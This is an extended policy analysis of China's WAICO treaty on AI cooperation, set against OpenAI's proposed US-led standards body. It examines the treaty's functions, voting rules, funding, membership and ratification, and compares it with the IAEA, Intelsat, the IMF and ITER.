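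In 2023 China had wanted to discuss such an institution within the UN. Negotiating WAICO there would have given the United States and its allies a say in the text, and would probably have taken years. China could instead draft an agreement with willing governments outside the UN and sign it within a year.

China answers that WAICO will support the UN's work. The treaty commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of the organization's functions is to bring AI governance closer to the UN process. SESEC lists this as one of WAICO's three work priorities, along with training and industrial cooperation, and says WAICO would help carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

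Magliveras thinks WAICO could also influence the UN. If WAICO produced its own rules, he argues, the UN would have good reason to bring it into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. WAICO's work would also be an obvious starting point if the UN's scientific panel ever had to draft a legal instrument. That is a remote possibility, since Magliveras finds no discussion of a UN treaty on AI. Bringing WAICO into the Dialogue would require only a group of states that come to UN meetings with an agreed position.

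### The treaty's purposes and functions

Magliveras summarizes the four purposes in Article 2 of the treaty. Members are to develop AI in a people-centred way and make it available to all. They are to expand cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development. They also undertake to close the gap between countries with and without AI, and to deal together with AI's risks while promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy technology.

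Article 3 restricts the organization to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- building a platform to match supply and demand among member states
- cooperating on capacity building, which means training people and developing institutions
- aligning and coordinating AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperating on science and technology, including an open-source ecosystem
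- promoting global AI governance and its convergence with the UN process
- working with other international organizations

The first function would make WAICO a kind of marketplace. SESEC connects it with "AI+", China's programme for bringing AI into existing industries, and expects it to aim at practical results. Presumably a health ministry, for example, would describe what it needed, and a company or institute in another member state would offer to supply it. The treaty's finance rules let WAICO earn revenue from cooperative projects. China would almost certainly be the main supplier. Its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and Xinhua counts over 6,200 AI companies in the country.

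Chinese officials mention capacity building more than any other function. SESEC expects it to include policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. On 9 November 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun again named practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South as the organization's focus.

The third function has the most to do with governance. Technical standards are shared specifications, such as data formats or test procedures, that allow products from different makers to work together. Governance rules are much broader and could include almost anything a government requires of a developer. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could turn its work here into legally binding principles and guidelines without negotiating another treaty. But the verbs in Article 3 are weaker, because a government can align and coordinate its rules with others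 while keeping the final decision. WAICO's members would also have to want binding rules, and nothing China has said about the organization suggests it is asking for them.

Open-source cooperation suits China's position in the market. Several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own servers. Around the time of the signing, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). If members build public services on open models, many of those models will be Chinese.

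### No testing of frontier models

None of the six functions in Article 3 is to test frontier models, inspect laboratories, license developers or collect reports of serious incidents. The article also gives WAICO no power to limit or slow development. Article 2 lists addressing AI's risks together as a purpose, but Article 3 has no matching safety function. Members would have to pursue that purpose through the general work on rules and standards, or through discussion.

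WAICO therefore overlaps very little with OpenAI's September standards on self-improvement, human oversight and incidents. The two plans are most alike on access to technology. Altman offered it to participants in his forum who followed its rules, and WAICO would offer it to members through the matching platform and open-source projects.

The restriction to civilian AI also excludes subjects such as autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear arms, on which Xi and Biden had agreed in Lima. Its effect on frontier models is less clear. A model that writes software for a bank can also be used to look for weaknesses in a power grid, and its developer may sell it to both civilian and military customers. Members could discuss the banking use at WAICO, but they would have to decide whether the organization's mandate covered the power grid use.

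China had an understandable reason to leave out testing. It is the only state on SESEC's list whose companies build models near the frontier, so a WAICO inspectorate would have examined only Chinese laboratories, while the American companies ahead of them would not have been inspected. Most of the other signatories also have more immediate concerns than controlling models they do not build.

The treaty lets the organization's Council set up subsidiary bodies and working groups as it sees fit, so members could later create one for safety testing. They would still need experts, access to models and the agreement of the country that hosts nearly all the relevant laboratories.

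### Public good or Chinese influence

Beijing's case for WAICO starts from a real lack of AI capacity among its members. SESEC describes most members' technological capabilities as limited, and few have any prospect of training a leading model themselves. Xi called the organization China's answer to the Global South's demands. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that he appreciated China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. A state news agency chose that quotation, but the number of signatures suggests that many governments at least saw no harm in joining.

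Washington had strengthened the Chinese argument a month before the signing, when it cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and showed how quickly other countries could lose an American model. Nobody can withdraw an open model from a government that has already downloaded it. For a country choosing between the two suppliers, that may matter more than benchmark scores.

Economists call something a "public good" if everyone can use it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. An open model comes close to meeting that definition, but the matching platform does not, because Article 3 reserves it for trade among member states. Training also falls short, because places are limited and whoever pays for it can choose whom to invite. Much of what WAICO plans to offer looks more like development aid and export promotion, which can be useful to the countries that receive them.

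Most analysts outside China emphasize influence. Magliveras places WAICO in a contest for soft power between China and the United States and calls it "a project devised and so far executed by one state". He thinks its promoters care little whether Western governments join and are looking mainly to Asia and Africa, whose states together dominate debate in the UN General Assembly. He also reports a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Brazil. BRICS issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. However, India, a founder of BRICS, is not on SESEC's membership list, which counts against that suggestion. Caixin Global sees the launch as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure.

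SESEC compares WAICO more specifically with the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether its open structure will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". The second could happen without pressure from Beijing. A ministry might send its staff to China for training, buy a system built on the model they had learned to use, and base its next tender on that system's specifications. Other suppliers could still bid, but switching to one would mean paying to retrain staff and convert data. After enough such purchases, the Chinese specification would in practice be the national standard, even without a WAICO vote.

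American technology companies have long benefited from the same process, so it is not unique to China. But it means that the same projects would bring both the aid and the influence. The best evidence of whether members have a real choice will be whether Brazilian, Malaysian or Russian suppliers win any of the platform's first contracts, and whether the standards that members adopt work equally well with systems from elsewhere.

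### Ratification and the start of operations

Under Article 15, the treaty enters into force after only three ratifications, two fewer than the Council of Europe's convention requires. Magliveras writes that this should let WAICO start work early, but that the organization could begin with just three members and no certainty about when the other signatories would follow. If membership did not then grow substantially, he writes, WAICO's future would be in doubt.

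China approved the treaty in less than four months. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles legislation between the full parliament's yearly sessions, voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026. The decision, carried by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no reservations or conditions. A legislature's vote is the domestic part of ratification, and a state normally completes the process by depositing a formal document with the treaty's depositary. Once China's ratification is complete, two more would be enough to bring WAICO into legal existence.

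Three days after the vote, Guo said that China, as initiator and host, was "now taking the lead to ratify", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). He counted 38 founding members, up from 29 at the signing and 37 on SESEC's list. "Founding member" is only a political title until a state ratifies. SESEC describes the eight states that followed the first 29 as "acceding", but it is probably using the word loosely, because legal accession would have committed those eight governments to the treaty before China committed itself.

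Guo also said that Xi had announced in July that WAICO "had come into being", but Guo was still promising to get the organization "up and running". SESEC reported some time after the July signings that WAICO's leadership and governance were not yet settled. Under the treaty, the Council chooses a chairperson at its annual plenary session, so the post presumably cannot be filled until the treaty is in force and the Council can meet.

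China has meanwhile kept recruiting members. At a meeting of the six Mekong river countries in early November, Wang Yi invited more of them to join, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026). Of the other five countries, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam were already on SESEC's list, leaving only Thailand, whose foreign minister co-chaired the meeting.

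## Who would lead: votes, staff, headquarters and money

China proposed WAICO, will host it and will probably pay for much of its work. Yet in the organization's Council it would have one vote, the same as Dominica, a Caribbean island of about 70,000 people. OpenAI has never defined the American leadership it wants. "Led by" can refer to at least five kinds of power, and a government can have some of them without the others:

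- convening the founders, which includes choosing whom to invite and usually writing the first draft
- holding the chair or running the secretariat, the permanent staff
- having extra votes or a veto
- doing the technical work that other members rely on
- controlling technology that members want

### Convening the founders

China invited governments to Shanghai, and 28 signed the agreement with it. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the presidential office, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Guterres told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported.

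A convener has the most influence over a treaty's wording. The treaty commits WAICO to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a slogan Beijing has long used to promote the Belt and Road Initiative. Because the slogan is already in the treaty, China doesn't have to persuade a future Council to adopt it. China will need other members' agreement on anything the treaty leaves open.

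OpenAI's proposal has no convener, because a company cannot call a treaty conference and the US government has not called one. France has come closest to filling that role, though it has not adopted the idea. It hosted the G7 lunch where Altman discussed a forum, and it convened the Security Council meeting where he asked for common standards.

### The chair, the staff and the host city

Article 5 of the WAICO treaty creates a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Under Article 6, the Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", as Magliveras quotes it. This wording allows a Chinese chair but makes it unlikely that China would hold the post permanently. Of the 37 states on SESEC's list, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe, so an African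 chair would be an obvious early choice.

The treaty does not define the chair's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council to define them in its rules of procedure. The chair would have little influence if the role were only to preside over a yearly meeting, but a good deal more if it included setting the agenda and deciding when members have tried hard enough to reach consensus.

The head of the Secretariat could be more powerful than the chair, because the staff work all year while delegates go home after the plenary. The staff would presumably write the papers that the Council discusses, run the matching platform and organize the training. WAICO's leadership was still unsettled after the signing, and it was unclear whether a Chinese official would head the Secretariat.

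The permanent headquarters in Shanghai gives China some influence whoever gets that job. The Secretariat will work close to Chinese ministries and AI companies and will probably recruit many of its junior staff locally. A host government also controls visas, though members can move a meeting if it refuses one. When the United States refused a visa in 1988 to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, the UN General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva to hear him.

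In OpenAI's September version, CAISI would run the standard-setting, which would make a US government office the closest thing to a secretariat. The staff of an international organization normally work for all its members, but CAISI's staff work for the US Commerce Department. The ten partner countries would have no say in who directs CAISI or what it works on. On paper, this gives the United States more control over the staff than the WAICO treaty gives China.

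### Votes in the WAICO Council

Under Article 7, the Council makes decisions in plenary sessions, which at least two-thirds of member states must attend. Members first seek consensus, which means a proposal passes if nobody objects. If they cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", the proposal needs support from two-thirds of the members present and voting. The rule counts members, so each state has one vote regardless of its population or payments.

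The table shows the result for four sizes of membership, assuming every state present votes for or against. Three is the minimum for the treaty to enter into force, and the larger numbers are counts of founding members at dates from the signing to November.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass at quorum | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
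| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

With 29 members, a two-thirds quorum is 20 states. If only 20 attend, a proposal needs 14 votes to reach a two-thirds majority. If all 29 attend, it needs 20, so 10 opponents can block it. Those 10 states could also block it by staying away, which would leave the meeting one short of a quorum.

Magliveras gives a lower figure, writing that with 29 members "the positive vote of any 13 members will carry the decision". But if 20 states vote and 13 are in favour, the proposal has 65 percent, short of two-thirds, and fails. He probably took two-thirds of 29, then two-thirds of the result, and rounded 12.9 up to 13. A quorum consists of whole states, so he should have rounded 19.3 up to 20 before calculating the majority.

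In the UN General Assembly, abstaining states count as present but not voting. The WAICO Council would probably follow this practice, although its rules of procedure could define "present and voting" differently. Under this practice, 13 votes would be enough if one of the 20 Council states abstained, because only 19 would be voting. If eight abstained, a proposal could pass by eight votes to four. A small group could therefore decide for all 29 members when attendance is poor and many governments abstain, but it would lose if all 20 Council states voted.

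Magliveras's example of a three-member Council needs the same correction. He writes that two members would form a quorum and one vote in favour could carry a decision. He is right about the quorum, but one vote is enough only if the other state abstains. If both vote, both must be in favour, because one out of two is only half. If all three states attend and vote, two can outvote the third.

If China were the third member in a Council of three, the other two could pass a decision over its objection or meet without it. They would be unlikely to try this in Shanghai, but they could, because China has no formal veto. Like any member, it can delay a decision by objecting while members are seeking consensus. Once the Council votes, China needs allies to block a decision, and at a full meeting of 37 or 38 members it would need 12.

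China should usually be able to find the 12 allies it needs to block a decision, since the other members are governments that chose to join its organization. Passing a contested proposal would be harder, because at a full meeting of 37 China would need 24 other votes. The 13 African members on SESEC's list could block a proposal by voting together, since the other 24 members would be one vote short. As China recruits more members, its own vote will also count for less. With 100 members, it would need 33 allies to block a decision.

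### Dues, donations and China's own spending

WAICO's members will pay annual contributions under Article 9. The Council will set them on a scale based on each state's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. It may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten classes and an additional one for its least developed members. Magliveras writes that it is not immediately clear why the founders chose this model. Nearly every country already has a postal class, which gives the Council a starting point for negotiating shares. States in higher classes will pay more, but each state will have one vote regardless of its contribution.

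The treaty also allows contributions from governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and other entities. The Council must approve them, and they may not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes or functions. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. On that reading, China could not add to its dues this way, although Chinese companies could still donate. Otherwise, China could pay for most of the organization's program outside the agreed scale.

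The condition on donations would stop a donor from changing WAICO's purposes, but it would do little to stop a donor from choosing which of them to fund. A Chinese company could pay to train officials from 20 countries on its own model, which would fit the treaty's aim of capacity building. The Council could refuse the money, but many of the states voting would have officials who had been offered places.

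WAICO may not need much money of its own. *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, includes a short assessment by its researcher Veronika Blablová. She writes that little is known about how WAICO will work or who will fund it. Xi has announced training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centers with other regions, and a weather-warning system that uses AI. WAICO looks to Blablová mostly like an "institutionalized container" for work that China already does with individual countries. If she is right, China could keep paying for this work from its own budget and deciding what it includes, and the Council would vote on only a small part of what happens in WAICO's name.

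Under OpenAI's September version, each country would presumably pay for its own safety institute, as it does now.

### Technical work and control of technology

China would influence WAICO largely through work that members don't vote on. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster, who heads the China program at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, gives examples such as training officials, setting technical standards, coordinating research and building lasting networks. He argues that this work gradually determines what governments regard as international best practice. Members could then promote China's approach in older and more influential institutions, so WAICO would not need to replace them. Caster objects to China's approach because he thinks it defers to state control of information. He also calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far.

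Blablová expects norms and standards to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. A ministry that builds a service on a Chinese model would also take on the model's faults. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of these models, though testing is not among its functions.

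In OpenAI's September version, the United States would lead mainly through technical work. Governments could ignore the standards, so voting rights would matter less than who wrote the tests. To measure self-improvement, for example, an agency could count the lines of code an AI system wrote or the experiments it chose and ran. A laboratory might look highly automated by one measure and much less so by the other. Whoever chose the measure would influence which companies attracted scrutiny, even if every country had formally agreed to it.

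CAISI is not the obvious agency for this job, because Britain coordinates the existing network of institutes and has by far the larger testing budget. If the work went to the best-equipped institute, a network that OpenAI describes as American-led might do much of its science in London. The United States would still have the companies with the most capable models, and CAISI's agreements would still give it access to those models before release.

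Washington leads most strongly through its control of those models, which it can exercise without any organization, as the June cutoff of Mythos and Fable showed. A member of Altman's forum might follow all its rules and still lose access, unless Washington promised to align its export decisions with the forum's. OpenAI has not asked the government for such a promise.

China has given up much of this control by allowing its companies to publish their models openly. Its influence depends on WAICO's members continuing to want the next version, and on Chinese companies continuing to publish it. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, doubts that open publishing is commercially secure. Anyone can run an open model, so its maker can't charge much for it, and competition among Chinese developers pushes prices down further. She warns that these companies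 may lack the money to keep competing. If some of them kept their best models private, members would have to pay for access, as American companies' customers do.

### The IAEA as a test of "US-led"

Lehane and Altman both used the IAEA as a model, so its rules are a good guide to what OpenAI could mean by American leadership. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research group Forethought, compares the agency with other bodies. Forethought describes the text as a rough note based partly on conversations with language models. In one place it gives the agency's founding year as 1946 instead of 1957, but its account of the agency's board is sound.

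All IAEA members belong to a General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes many of the important decisions. The outgoing Board selects 13 countries with advanced nuclear technology to fill seats, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members. Each governor has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. The budget and the election of the Director General, who runs the staff, need a two-thirds majority.

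The United States and China both sit on the IAEA's Board as advanced nuclear countries, and neither has a veto. If all 35 governors vote, 18 can pass an ordinary decision over American objections. To block a budget, the United States needs 11 allies, compared with the 12 that China would need at a full WAICO meeting of 37. So for the most important decisions, the United States has about as much formal power on the Board as China would have in WAICO's Council. On ordinary questions it has less, because blocking them takes half the votes instead of a third.

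American influence over the IAEA came from other sources. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. American diplomats worked on early drafts of its statute with a few allies, then brought the Soviet Union, India and others into the negotiations. A conference approved the statute in 1956. The first Director General, Sterling Cole, was a former US congressman. The United States has long been the largest contributor to the regular budget and pays about a quarter of it. In the early years it also had reactors and enriched uranium that other countries wanted. It supplied many of these countries directly under bilateral agreements, which left the new agency with less to distribute than its founders had planned.

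The IAEA is therefore "US-led" in the sense that the United States convened the founders, provided much of the money and controlled technology that members wanted, but the United States did not get extra votes or permanent control of the staff. China's position in WAICO is similar, with one large difference. The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and was a member from the beginning, whereas the United States has no part in WAICO.

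China joined the IAEA in 1984, 27 years after the agency began work. This is good evidence that China can accept an institution whose rules it did not write, but weaker evidence that it would join an American-led one at the start, when other governments are still deciding who leads it. Altman's argument that Cold War rivals founded the IAEA together applies to the Soviet Union but not to China.

The great powers could also accept a vote without a veto on the IAEA's Board because the agency's authority is limited. As Forethought explains, the Board can report a country that breaks its commitments to the UN Security Council but cannot act against it directly. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, so either can block enforcement there after losing a Board vote. Altman and Pachocki suggested in June that an AI body could itself order a laboratory to slow down.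 Neither government could use its Security Council veto to stop such an order, so each would have much more reason to demand a veto inside the organization.

### Bodies with stronger American control

The United States led Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite system, much more fully than it led the IAEA. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted the public-relations benefits of an international organization and gave up some control to get them. Members' votes depended on their use of international telephone links. Under the interim agreements of 1964 to 1973, newcomers could take only a limited share of the votes, so the United States kept at least 50.5 percent. The Soviet Union was not a member. Comsat, an American company, managed the system.

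Even then the United States could not make every decision alone. Without unanimous agreement, proposals on major matters such as budgets, contracts and launches needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which in practice meant some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them forever. The permanent agreements that followed in 1973 limited the American share to 40 percent.

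The September version of OpenAI's proposal is closer to Intelsat than to the IAEA, because an American institution would run the technical work, American companies would provide most of the technology, and the main rival would be outside. Unlike Intelsat's members, who jointly owned something they all used and voted on how to run it, OpenAI's partner countries would have no joint ownership and no votes.

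The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic trouble, offers a narrower form of control. Votes depend mainly on the size of each member's economy, and amending the fund's rules or changing members' shares takes 85 percent of the votes. The United States has just over 15 percent and is the only country that can block such changes alone. China belongs to the fund, so it has accepted an American veto in at least one organization. Forethought notes that the 85 percent rule is now blocking changes to the shares, while China has too few votes for the size of its economy and the United States has too many.

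ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, includes both the United States and China and gives neither an advantage over the other. Votes are weighted by contribution, so Europe has 45.6 percent, while the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea have 9.1 percent each. Electing the Director-General, setting the budget and admitting new members all require unanimity, so every member, including the United States and China, can veto these decisions.

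## Who could join, and on what terms

Any state can join WAICO, whatever it does with AI at home. Altman's forum would offer technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". By November 2026, China and 37 other governments had signed the WAICO treaty. No government had accepted Altman's offer, because the forum did not exist yet. The value of that offer depends on what the US government would let American companies release, and on how much a country can already do with Chinese models that are free to download.

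### Two rules of entry

Under Article 10 of the WAICO treaty, any state can join if the Council approves. SESEC's summary of the terms mentions no condition about an applicant's AI laws, testing capacity or political system. The Council may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. Article 17 lets a member leave with one year's notice, the same period the United States gave before it left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

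BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reproduces in full the chair's statement from the July conference, which repeats that WAICO "shall be open to all countries". Council approval could still matter a great deal. If the 27 EU states, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States all joined the 38 existing members, they would make up 31 of 69, enough to block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. The existing members would therefore have good reason to admit them slowly.

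Opening membership to "any state" also limits who can join. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no realistic chance of entering an organization that China hosts. The EU is not a state, so under SESEC's wording it could only be an observer, although France or Germany could become a full member. The Council of Europe's convention, however, let the EU sign in its own right.

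Until the treaty enters into force, there is no Council to approve applicants, and governments have joined the founding group by signing. Bangladesh's foreign ministry said on 1 August that the country would initially join as an observer instead, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Naya Diganta. The ministry gave no reason, and Bangladesh cannot become an observer until the Council meets.

OpenAI has published much less about entry. Altman did not say which rules participants would have to follow, who would judge whether they had followed them, or whether a government could observe for a year before committing. WAICO's members joined first and will negotiate any common rules later, each with a vote, whereas a government that joined Altman's forum late would have to accept rules already written to get the technology.

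### The signatories

SESEC lists 37 signatories and counts Russia as Asian.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
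| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The next eight countries signed with less ceremony. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, Vietnam sent its chargé d'affaires, and the other five sent their ambassadors in Beijing. All eight signed the agreement itself, so they still have to ratify it, as do the original 29. A 38th country had joined by 9 November, when Guo gave the new total, but he did not name the country in the remarks Xinhua carried.

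According to SESEC, a Chinese body for scientific exchange estimated that the 37 states account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. But based on recent population figures, they have about 3.3 billion people, or roughly 40 percent of the world total, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. Their share of the world's land is also nearer 40 percent.

The United States has not signed, nor have the other six G7 countries, India, the EU or any EU member state. Several other countries that spend heavily on AI or have large populations have not signed either, including South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Mexico and Nigeria. Only five of the 19 countries in the G20 have signed: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa.

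The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the security group that China and Russia dominate, had ten members at the start of 2026, and all but India are on SESEC's list of WAICO signatories. But most African and Latin American signatories have no such tie to Beijing, and several also belong to Western-backed forums.

Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and Serbia hosted its summit in Belgrade in December 2024. Georgia was among the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's convention. Kenya, which belongs to the network of safety institutes, signed the WAICO treaty in July. In September, OpenAI named it as one of the ten countries whose institutes would help develop American-led standards.

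These governments evidently see no conflict in joining both. Kenya could compare test results with Britain and the United States while sending officials to Shanghai for training, since WAICO does no testing and the network offers little training. Belonging to both would become difficult only if one side demanded exclusivity. OpenAI has not said whether membership in a Chinese-led body would count against a country. If it did, the network could lose its only African member.

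### Why governments signed or stayed out

The signatories' public explanations are mostly general. Those from Ethiopia and Cambodia could apply to almost any technology agreement. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that membership reflected the country's "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), from the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, uses nearly the same terms, mentioning digital transformation and cooperation in emerging technologies.

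Pakistan promised to support AI cooperation across the Global South and backed efforts to close the gap in access to AI, as Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026) reported. An unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity and that it "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

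At the conference, Xi said that over five years China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up application centers with six regional groups, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. The training is modest in scale. If China divided the places equally among the other 36 states on SESEC's list, each would receive about 28 a year.

China has not reserved these benefits for WAICO members either. Xi offered the training to developing countries in general. The regional groups include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which Thailand and the Philippines belong, and the Arab League, to which Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong. None of these four countries is on SESEC's list. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening of the conference, but his country did not sign. A government outside WAICO can therefore get much of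 what China offers, though it would have no vote in the Council and no place on the matching platform.

Joining commits a government to little, which probably explains more signatures than any single benefit does. Members pay annual dues, but the treaty does not require them to regulate their companies or give up other partners. Signing also gives ministers something to announce on a visit to China. South Africa's science minister, Blade Nzimande, signed during an official visit that included a meeting with his Chinese counterpart, BRICS Africa Channel reports. South Africa may have signed as much for its relations with Beijing as for AI governance.

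India's absence is harder to explain by cost. India probably stayed out partly because it wants to speak for the Global South itself. It hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026, and joining a Shanghai-based organization would concede that role to China, a rival with which it has an unresolved border dispute. India also has other options, since it belongs to the Global Partnership on AI and appears on OpenAI's list of ten.

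Access to chips may have influenced the Gulf states. Oman signed, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are building large data centers with American chips, did not. The United States has often asked countries that want such chips to limit their technology ties with China. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has said publicly that it stayed out to protect its access to chips.

### What American technology is worth as a reward

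Altman's offer is awkward because the forum would be promising things it does not own. Companies own the models, and the US government decides whether they may sell them abroad. SiliconANGLE reported that around the time of the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government had approved. Altman's article appeared the same week Anthropic restored Fable 5, one of the two models it had withdrawn.

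The June order gave foreign governments a reason to want a forum that could protect them from another such order. For Altman's reward to be credible, the Commerce Department would therefore have to make a commitment, for example to let participants in good standing keep their access unless the department showed a specific security threat.

Washington also uses access to AI chips to reward allies for help unrelated to AI safety. By July 2026 it had relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates after that country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A government that can get chips by being a useful ally has less need to earn them by testing models or reporting incidents, and one that does both carefully may still get chips later than a better-placed ally.

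Foreign buyers can also get American AI through the American AI Exports Program, without joining the forum or any other international body. President Trump created the program by executive order on 23 July 2025, three days before Li proposed WAICO. Groups of American companies put together packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and federal agencies help with financing and diplomacy. Buyers need Washington's approval and enough money. The program is meant to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

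The forum and the export program would conflict. Access to American systems would be a stronger reward for following safety standards if countries that ignored them were refused, but the export program works best when as many countries as possible buy those systems before Chinese suppliers reach them. If officials refused a sale because the customer had ignored a safety standard, they might lose the contract to a Chinese competitor.

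Freely downloadable Chinese models limit the value of access to American models. The best Chinese ones trail the best American ones by some months, so a country that refuses the forum's rules and goes without American access can usually get roughly the same capabilities some months later. That delay will stay about the same length as American models improve, as long as Chinese companies keep pace and keep publishing their models.

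Whether the delay matters depends on the task. A ministry that wants to translate textbooks or sort tax queries would gain little from the newest model, and might prefer one it can adapt and run on its own servers. But a bank or power company defending its network might accept inspections or reporting duties to get a model even a few months earlier, because its attackers may already have a better one. Altman's reward would therefore be most persuasive in cybersecurity, which is also where the US government is most nervous about exporting models.

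Chips are a stronger inducement than models, because countries can download free models but still need chips to run them. Even if an operator compressed each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to four bits, a common way to save memory, the model would occupy about 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of the fast memory such models run in, so the operator would need a second server. Smaller models need much less memory. But a poor country that turns to China for the largest free models may still have to ask Washington for the hardware, unless Chinese chipmakers can supply enough.

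### What China would get from a US-led body

Altman's exchange is easy to understand for most countries, which would accept rules in return for technology they cannot make. The nuclear system he cites worked similarly. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA inspection and, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union and China already had the weapons and the technology, so they took part for other reasons. China's position in AI is closer to that of the nuclear powers than to that of the countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.

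Beijing would gain relatively little from access to American models. Chinese developers are only some months behind, and the government would hesitate to run ministries or banks on systems that Washington could switch off. American companies have also been unwilling to sell to China. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. To give China access, a forum would have to change these companies' policies as well as the US government's.

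China wants chips far more, but OpenAI has never said whether the forum would supply advanced ones to China. American export controls help keep Chinese laboratories behind, and in June OpenAI called the resulting lead in computing power a safety strategy. Rewarding China with advanced chips would shrink the lead that is supposed to justify American leadership. If the forum withheld them, China would be following the same rules as other participants for a smaller reward.

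Beijing can also bargain for chips without accepting AI rules. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He did not ask Chinese laboratories to submit to safety tests. Beijing will now expect similar offers, so it has less reason to accept inspections in the hope of getting a licence that the president can grant by himself.

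China's duties as a member would be more definite than its rewards. If it joined under OpenAI's September standards, its companies would measure how far their systems were automating AI research, follow rules on human oversight, and report serious incidents using common categories. Chinese officials would worry about what these reports revealed to the United States. But they would receive the same information about American laboratories, which could be the most valuable thing on offer. Beijing cannot easily find out how close OpenAI or Anthropic is to automating its own research, and shipments of chips would not provide that information.

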